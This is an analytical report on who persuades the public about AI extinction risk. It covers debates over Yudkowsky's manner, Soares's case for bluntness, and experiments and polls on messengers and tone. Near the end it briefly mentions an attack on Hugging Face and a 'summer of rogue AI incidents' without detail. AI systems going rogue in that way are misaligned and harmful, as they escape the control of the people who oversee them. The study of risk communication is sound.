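Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argued that bluntness also works. If advocates act ashamed of believing that AI may kill everyone, he wrote, listeners will treat the belief as shameful. He recalled a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing any of them said was that future AIs might help Iranians with nuclear material. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

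Soares also said that before the book he had written with Yudkowsky came out, they had approached about seven national security professionals about it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. This was a much stronger response than he had expected.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from only seven people. Even if they had been a random sample of their profession, five favourable answers would be compatible with a true share between about 29% and 96%. Nobody sent a milder book to a similar group for comparison. Soares openly reported that most people who worked in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, and that the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not yet endorse it publicly.

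Soares also acknowledged a case he could not settle. Some friends of his had helped to draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised them to say explicitly that AI threatened extinction and to demand much stronger rules, but they did not. The legislature weakened the bill further before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He thought politicians took it for ordinary interference in a growing industry, and that a bill asking for annual reports about the end of the world looked "fishy". He accepted that each of them was interpreting the failure to fit what they already thought. The drafter said that the endorsements for the book were "slightly breaking" their idea of where the Overton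 window was, but pointed out that success in 2025 does not show that bluntness would have worked in 2023.

Soares conceded in a footnote that apparent arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. He wanted people to be courageous in what they say, and thought anyone could do this politely. A commenter went further and warned against treating a contested belief as obvious, because a listener who does not find it obvious will wonder whether the speaker thinks they are an idiot. One of the commenter's own talks had been criticised for this. So Soares's argument supports Yudkowsky mentioning airstrikes if he believes they may be necessary, but it does not justify insults such as comparing someone with a potted plant.

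### Different speakers for different listeners

Others objected to the search for one ideal messenger because listeners differ. The most developed version of this argument was a comment on *Please Be Serious* that compared Yudkowsky with Richard Stallman. The commenter did not think Yudkowsky represented AI risk as well as Stallman had represented free software, but preferred "many nets" to one wide net. The commenter also argued that, since even billionaires now talked about extinction, there was room for a few sillier people to try out arguments that respectable speakers might use later.

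Some people in policy made a similar case that did not involve eccentrics. Tyre had met one who wanted a new campaigning organisation to deliberately avoid matching its message to that of people in policy. This person thought groups with different beliefs about what a good future requires should ask for different policies. Tyre suspected that advisers were preventing the range of respectable opinion from shifting by all trying to stay within it.

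The argument depends on how separate the audiences are. Suppose, using invented figures, that an audience contains 50 unusual people and 950 ordinary ones. A conventional speaker persuades 5 of the unusual people and 190 (20%) of the ordinary ones. Adding an eccentric speaker brings in another 15 of the unusual people. But if the ordinary people also hear him, and the conventional speaker can then persuade only 18% of them, the campaign loses 19 people, for a net loss of four. Adding him could still be worthwhile if the 15 go on to do research or start organisations, as several of Yudkowsky's early readers did, but for a campaign that needs votes, losing the 19 matters more.

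Campaigners cannot keep these audiences apart, because clips from podcasts spread freely. Free software did reach different listeners through different people, but some of its more respectable advocates had distanced themselves from Stallman. In 1998 a group of programmers began to promote much the same software under a new name, "open source", partly to get away from his moral language.

### Clothes and private life

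One critic called it authoritarian to tell others how to dress or whom to talk to, and gave *Please Be Serious* a strong downvote. Another commenter, who would have wanted ordinary clothes only for a meeting with the president, would not endorse a rule that public figures must give up harmless fun because audiences dislike it, just as they would not want a gay person to have to hide their sexuality for public approval. They added that nobody has to be a saint, and that if they were over forty, tired and convinced that the world would probably end in their lifetime, they would be sad not to wear the clothes they liked.

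The author replied that clothes are much easier to change than sexuality, and that Yudkowsky had worn normal ones before. The author added that the post was about him "as a spokesperson for AI safety" and not as a person, and that they would not have written it about what he wore at home. The reply seems right about the hat, since people who seek attention for a cause can expect comments on how they do it, and a hat is easy to change.

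This distinction is weaker than it looks because nobody had appointed Yudkowsky as a spokesperson. He became one because podcasts invited him and people listened. The community therefore could not remove him, or fairly expect him to follow the rules of an appointed spokesperson. MIRI, which raises money partly to talk to the public, has more right to influence how he behaves when he speaks for it, and its donors can reasonably ask whether his appearances are a good use of its reputation.

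### Rewarding silence

In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Andrew Critch (2023) wrote that he thought people were criticising OpenAI too much. Critch had worked at MIRI, signed the pause letter early, and put humanity's chance of surviving the next fifty years at about 20%. He thought OpenAI was an easier target than other laboratories because its products and public statements were easy to find. He worried that if critics concentrated on the company that had said most about the danger, which he called "shooting the messenger", present and future companies would learn to say less.

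Critch thought something similar had already happened to Yann LeCun. He had once found LeCun's views on AI thoughtful, even where he disagreed. Between about 2015 and 2020, many advocates of AI safety had been extremely rude to LeCun, in public and in private. By 2023 Critch thought LeCun's public opinions on AI safety were much worse, and he partly blamed the people who had been rude. He regretted not objecting sooner and feared that the same would happen to Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. His explanation is plausible, but LeCun also worked for Meta throughout those years, and he may just have disagreed more openly as the subject became more prominent.

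In the same post, Critch took a harsher line on Microsoft, proposing to ban it from training large AI models because he thought it had released them recklessly. One reader pointed out that Microsoft could release those models only because OpenAI had partnered with it. Another reversed Critch's phrase, arguing that people should not thank a messenger for news of a disaster the messenger had helped to cause. That reader guessed that OpenAI had brought systems like ChatGPT forward by three to seven years, time that researchers could have spent on alignment, but admitted that the figure was "just my eyeballing".

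Both replies question whether OpenAI deserved credit, but Critch's point about incentives does not depend on that. A company has a reason to be open as long as it gains more from openness than it loses from the extra criticism. Critics can preserve that reason by criticising open companies less harshly or secretive ones more harshly. They can still criticise what a company does, as long as they don't punish it for what it admits.

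A campaign in London in October 2023 shows how people can suffer for being frank about AI risk. The group ControlAI, which did not then say who ran it, hired a truck to drive around Parliament Square with a video of Christiano. In the video he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% and the overall chance of doom at about 50%. A message on the back of the truck attacked responsible scaling, which he supported. Eric Neyman, who worked at Christiano's organisation, thought the truck was an attack on Christiano, while others thought it accurately quoted an expert. Either way, his opponents could use his estimates like this only because he had stated them publicly. ControlAI's website later named its director, who also worked at Conjecture, Leahy's company.

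The same argument applies to Yudkowsky, who spelled out what enforcing a moratorium might involve. People who called for a strong treaty but left the enforcement vague got far less abuse than he did, and any advocates who noticed this would have learned to be vague too.

### The critics' answer

People who criticized Yudkowsky's manner could reply that they had no power over him. They could not take away his column in TIME or his invitations, and he was free to ignore them, which he mostly did. Saying what effect a public figure has is also an honest statement of belief, and a community that values candour has no obvious reason to exclude it.

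Some critics of outspoken advocates also thought that they were themselves under pressure to keep quiet. An admirer of Eliezer Yudkowsky who criticised his TED talk had been "afraid to say this in this community" but thought that somebody needed to. The replies were friendly, and one changed the critic's mind, so the fear may have been exaggerated, but it had some basis. After lilly showed the TIME article to four friends and somebody worried about the publicity, another forum user considered downvoting the worry because they disliked "PR-criticism" of people who disclose true and widely available information. Such a norm protects frank speakers from one kind of pressure, but it also discourages others from speaking frankly about them.

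Critch said he thought late May 2023 was a poor time to protest against AI companies, but added that society works better when people don't feel that somebody like him has shut them down. He supported their right to protest even when he disliked the message or the timing.

### Advice, criticism and demands to withdraw

Much of the disagreement came from treating very different requests as the same. A friend might privately advise Yudkowsky to prepare for an interview, a stranger might post that his last interview went badly, and a petitioner might ask him to stop giving interviews. The objections apply more strongly to some of these than to others.

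| Objection | Private advice | Public criticism | Demand to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can coordinate the speakers | Does not apply, since one person can take advice without anyone else agreeing | Hardly applies | Applies in part, because others may go on saying the same things |
| Honesty | Applies if the advice is to hide a belief | Applies if the critic ignores whether the statement is true | Applies if nobody else would state the belief |
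| Listeners differ | Applies if everyone gets the same advice | Hardly applies | Applies strongly |
| Personal liberty | Hardly applies | Applies to remarks about private life | Applies strongly if the critic can enforce the demand |
| Others learn to say less | Does not apply, since nobody else sees it | Applies if critics punish frankness | Applies strongly |

Almost none of these objections apply to private advice, but outsiders cannot know how much Yudkowsky received. He has said that he tried to improve many times when he was younger.

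Demands to withdraw are the hardest to defend, though *Please Be Serious* asked for less than its critics sometimes implied. Its author wanted Yudkowsky to keep writing, so he could still have stated his beliefs in full, and suggested Soares, who shared them, as a speaker. That answers much of the objection from honesty, but not the commenters who thought Yudkowsky reached people no one else reached.

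Advising Yudkowsky on how to speak may differ little from demanding that he withdraw. He has said that he would stop talking if he had to be polite, so critics who ask only for better manners may have to decide whether they would prefer his silence.

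## What experiments and polls show about messengers

In April 2023, while forum users were guessing how the public would react to Yudkowsky's TIME article, the Existential Risk Observatory, a small Dutch nonprofit, tested the article on fifty Americans. It recruited 350 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and showed each of seven news items on AI risk to fifty of them. The other items included a CNN piece with Stuart Russell, a CNBC piece with Gary Marcus, and a Fox News article about Hinton's cautious remark on extinction. Before and after seeing the news item, participants listed three events that might cause human extinction within a century, estimated the chance that AI would cause it, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

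| Item | Rise in average estimate of extinction by AI (percentage points) | Rise in average concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in TIME | 11 | 1.3 |
| Russell on CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| Marcus on CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist on AI going rogue | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video on the White House's response | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Barten and Yampolskiy in TIME | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article on Hinton | about 4 | 0.9 |

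Yudkowsky raised participants' estimates of the chance of extinction more than anyone else did. After reading him, 48% of participants added AI to their list of dangers or moved it up, the same share as for Russell and Marcus. The share for the Fox News items was about 30%. The most credentialed person on the list ranked near the bottom. The prediction that Yudkowsky's article would "just alienate people" looks wrong for ordinary readers, at least in the first few minutes after reading it.

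*Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports the observatory's results on policy as well. Averaged over the items, support for a six-month pause by the laboratories rose from 24% to 39%. It was highest, at 54%, among those who had seen Russell or Marcus. The reported likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause rose most among Yudkowsky's readers and Russell's viewers, by 1.5 points out of 10, though the question did not ask which way they would vote.

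These results don't isolate the effect of the speaker. Over 80% of participants expressed some trust in TIME, CNN, CNBC or The Economist, compared with 55% for the Fox News article. A commenter pointed out that Prolific's users are educated and liberal, and 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump, so Hinton's result may have been weaker because Fox News quoted him. The news story also included only one cautious remark from him, while Yudkowsky had a whole article to make his case. There was no control group, and participants answered the same questions about extinction before and after reading about AI and extinction, so they could easily guess what the researcher hoped to see.

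The published figures also cannot show whether the article hardened anybody against the cause, which was what Yudkowsky's critics most feared, because of how responses were counted. The observatory's *Paper Summary* of an earlier study, with 500 American and Dutch participants, explains that people who lowered their estimate after seeing an item were counted with those who did not change theirs. A reader objected to this.

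Readers of the earlier study also disagreed about why a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking had done especially well. One credited Hawking's reputation as a genius whom few people find politically controversial. Another found that most of the clip was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, who spoke very smoothly. A CNBC article that was mostly about Hawking had unremarkable results.

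### The same words from different people

Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss tested how a source's credibility affects persuasion in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951). They gave Yale students identical articles attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. An article on nuclear submarines, for instance, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or Pravda, the Soviet newspaper. Immediately afterwards, a net 23% of readers had moved towards the article's position when the source was credible, compared with about 7% when it was not. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, because readers of the credible source had drifted back from the article's position while the others had moved towards it.

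The immediate result supports people who wanted a more credible voice for AI risk, and the later result suggests the advantage may not last. But hardly any two people in the AI safety community differ in credibility as much as Oppenheimer and Pravda did for American students during the Cold War.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, compared two much more similar sources, a scientist and a journalist reporting scientists' findings. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts, which described AI as either good or bad for the environment and came from one of the two sources. Participants then rated AI's environmental effect from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from the scientist and by 30 when it came from the journalist. Both positive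 versions raised it by between 20 and 21 points.

Across the other outcomes, which included support for regulation, the source made a significant difference only once, to people's preference for a refrigerator with AI in it. The researchers measured more than a dozen outcomes with both positive and negative texts, so chance would probably have produced about one such difference.

This weakens the idea that a scientist's name makes a message about AI more persuasive than somebody else's would. It doesn't refute the idea, because a journalist who reports scientists' findings gains some of their authority. The participants also read only a few sentences and never saw the messenger, whereas most complaints about Yudkowsky were about how he behaves in conversation. Environmental damage from data centres is also much easier to believe in than human extinction.

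### How large a fair test would be

No published experiment seems to have asked two people known for warning about AI to read out the same text. Such a test would need many more participants than the observatory had.

Suppose that after hearing one speaker, 50% of listeners say they are concerned about extinction from AI, and after the other 55% do. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists. The number of people needed for each speaker is

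n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45] / (0.05)² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The expression in square brackets measures how much the answers vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the researcher wants to detect. Comparing two speakers therefore takes about 3,120 people. If 30% don't return for a second survey some weeks later, the researcher must start with about 4,460. Testing whether the five-point gap is five points larger among Republicans than among Democrats would take roughly four times as many people as the basic test.

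With fifty people per item, the same formula gives a smallest reliably detectable difference of about 28 points. So the observatory could show that news items changed people's answers, but it could not rank Yudkowsky, Russell and Marcus. Even the gap between 48% for Yudkowsky and about 30% for Fox News falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The harm to colleagues that some of Yudkowsky's critics described would be even harder to detect. In the invented example earlier in this report, 2% of an audience would hold their dislike of him against another researcher. To detect a fall from 50% to 48% in the share willing to listen to that researcher, an experimenter would need about 9,800 people who had heard Yudkowsky first and 9,800 who had not. Forum users could not have noticed or ruled out an effect of that size from their own conversations.

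### Frightening and hopeful versions

Some critics would have accepted the same speaker with a calmer tone. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment on tone from her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles, all explaining that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One covered only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

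The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. It also produced the most support for a six-month pause. But readers found it less credible than the others, which reduced its effect. All three articles increased support for regulating AI through a federal agency. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, apparently because its readers were more inclined to think regulation would work, but the difference was not statistically significant.

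Frightening people did not backfire on average, which is what Yudkowsky's defenders would expect, but it reduced credibility, which his critics had predicted. The best tone may depend on what the speaker wants, since a campaigner for a pause gains more from fear than one asking for a regulator. Johanna warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Another forum user noted that she used only one article per tone, so some other property of the articles could explain the differences.

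University of Zurich researchers tested the older complaint, made by Emily Bender and repeated by Andrew Ng, that talk of doom distracts people from present harms. According to Neuroscience News, they ran three experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw headlines about catastrophic risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits. The university's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that people worried more about present problems than about threats to humanity's survival, and that the apocalyptic headlines did not reduce that worry. The experiments therefore give little support to the claim that talk of doom distracts the public, though it may still distract regulators with limited time.

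### Whom people say they trust

Scientists mostly lead in polls on trust. In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 American adults, published by the Future of Life Institute, respondents most trusted AI researchers at universities and international bodies for guidance on AI safety, followed by researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. That share was 30% among those very concerned about AI's long-term effects, so many people who were already worried would be hard to reach through any messenger. Most respondents got their information about AI from other sources, most often social media, traditional news and science communicators.

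University researchers also polled well before ChatGPT. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by the Center for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, 50% trusted them to build AI, according to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019). Almost as many, 49%, trusted the American military to build it, which suggests that people were expressing general confidence in each institution. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), more people distrusted than trusted universities and schools to use AI responsibly, by three percentage points, compared with 14 points for AI companies and 28 for the federal government. The 2026 figures measure trust to use AI responsibly, which is not quite the same as trust in warnings about it.

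The best poll on belief, AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), was not about AI. It asked 1,036 adults in the summer of 2026 what would make them very or extremely likely to think a piece of information was true. Verification by scientists was chosen by 49%, by federal agencies by 19%, by the media by 17% and by a business by 13%. Only 12% chose information that came from someone they agreed with politically. That last figure is hard to believe, and it is a reason to doubt the others, because people are poor judges of what persuades them.

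AI scientists may also be trusted less than scientists in general. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* found that a panel of American adults between 2023 and 2025 rated them lower than climate scientists, largely because people thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. Hinton and Bengio say much the same about their own field. Listeners might trust them more for admitting it or less for having been part of it, and the panel's ratings don't show which.

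In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read excerpts by different writers also had a favourite, Russell's on alignment. This supports the LessWrong readers who had suggested him in 2023. But reading the excerpts increased the experts' concern only slightly, and the increase was statistically uncertain, so they could approve of an explanation without changing their opinions, much as Ng had after talking to Hinton.

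### Chief executives and a real incident

The heads of AI companies were the most newsworthy signatories of the 2023 statement, and the research firm Engagious has tested how well their warnings persuade people. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt while listening to a script. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script argued that people should fear a catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of one. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

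Engagious had not expected to need a real example, but for the second round, in August, it replaced the three men with a plain account of July's attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. What had sounded like conjecture now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

The firm published no scores or sample size, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, including adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The comparison is therefore weak evidence at best. Still, it suggests that an incident may persuade people whom no available speaker could, and any speaker can describe it. The 2023 argument could hardly consider this, because no such incident had happened yet.

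Participants in the first round also favoured six specific measures, including government testing and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This challenges the view that the public must accept the danger of extinction before it will support new rules. The measures were much milder than a worldwide ban. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the United States accepted, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

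### Extreme allies and outspoken scientists

On the EA Forum, NickLaing suggested that Yudkowsky might make moderate advocates look reasonable, while titotal feared that he would discredit them. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, tested both possibilities on other causes. In two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one on animal rights and one on climate change, participants read about a moderate group within a movement, and some also read about a radical one. Those who did supported the moderate group more, because it seemed less extreme and they identified with it more closely.

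This favours NickLaing only slightly, because the effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, not from a radical agenda. Yudkowsky has an extreme agenda but conventional tactics. Judging by these experiments, his demand for a worldwide ban would do little to make a licensing scheme look moderate. The researchers also measured support for the moderate group, which can rise even as the public comes to dislike the cause as a whole.

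Their design could test the claim that Yudkowsky was making other people look less respectable, an effect nobody has measured. An experimenter could show some people a clip of him before an alignment researcher's pitch for funding, show others only the pitch, and compare how the two groups rated the researcher.

Another worry was that scientists lose credibility when they call for a particular policy. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), an experiment with 1,235 Americans. Each read a Facebook post in which a fictional climate scientist either reported a finding or went further, in some versions by recommending a specific policy. His credibility stayed high when he called for limits on carbon emissions from power plants and fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Similarly, Hinton probably loses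 little credibility by asking for a regulator like the one for drugs. But the nuclear power result suggests that the policy matters, and people may judge a scientist who supports airstrikes on data centres more harshly. The experiment did not test insults to a president, so it offers little evidence about the effect of Hinton's remarks on Trump.

### Looking for opposed camps

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults. When asked how risky AI is for society, 48.7% of Democrats, 47.0% of Republicans and 49.5% of independents chose one of the top two categories on a five-point scale. Among all respondents, the largest group, 37%, chose the middle category, and 2.9% thought AI not at all risky. The public was not divided into two camps on this question, by party or otherwise, as it might have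 been if Yudkowsky had split opinion on AI. But the question covered every kind of risk, and someone who fears for their job may still find the idea of extinction ridiculous.

The closest measurement of a speaker moving people in opposite directions comes from a talk by Nate Soares, whom *Please Be Serious* had preferred to Yudkowsky as a speaker. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the book he had written with Yudkowsky, then answered a moderator's objections and the audience's questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared anonymous answers from 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates,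 six lowered them and 54 did not change theirs.

The paper's headline figure, a median that rose from 50% to 70%, makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from wide bands and the median moved up by one band. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine became more worried and none became less worried. Of the ten self-described experts, none became more worried and two became less worried. The experts' response resembles Ng's reaction to Hinton, though that comparison is based on two people.

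Six out of 89 is a small minority, but these people had chosen to spend an evening hearing that AI would kill everyone, and they began with estimates far above those of most AI researchers. Another forty people answered the first survey but not the second, so the paper could not have counted any that Soares had put off. Soares also co-wrote the paper, and the study had no control group or second speaker. The survey shows that a sympathetic audience moved a little further towards him, but Yudkowsky might have done as well or better with the same audience.

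### After the first few minutes

Nearly all these researchers asked people their opinions straight after the message. The observatory did not measure how long its effects lasted, but cited earlier research in which about half of such changes persisted. Brodeur and colleagues recorded what people said they would buy and support, and Johanna asked whether people intended to read or talk more about AI. These answers don't show what people actually did.

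The observatory has tracked public awareness for longer, by asking fresh samples to name three things that could cause human extinction and counting those who mention AI unprompted. About 7% did so in December 2022 and 12% the following April. Two later posts reported further rises, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* and then *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The second tentatively attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and a summer of rogue AI incidents. Speakers probably contributed too, but this kind of survey can't separate their effect from that of ChatGPT, the newspapers and the incidents.

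In July 2023, according to Kestin and Soares, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, yet the United States still had no national law requiring AI companies to act on it when OpenAI asked for mandatory rules in September 2026. Officials make such laws, and none of these experiments recruited any. The nearest evidence still comes from the handful of national security professionals to whom Soares and Yudkowsky sent their book.
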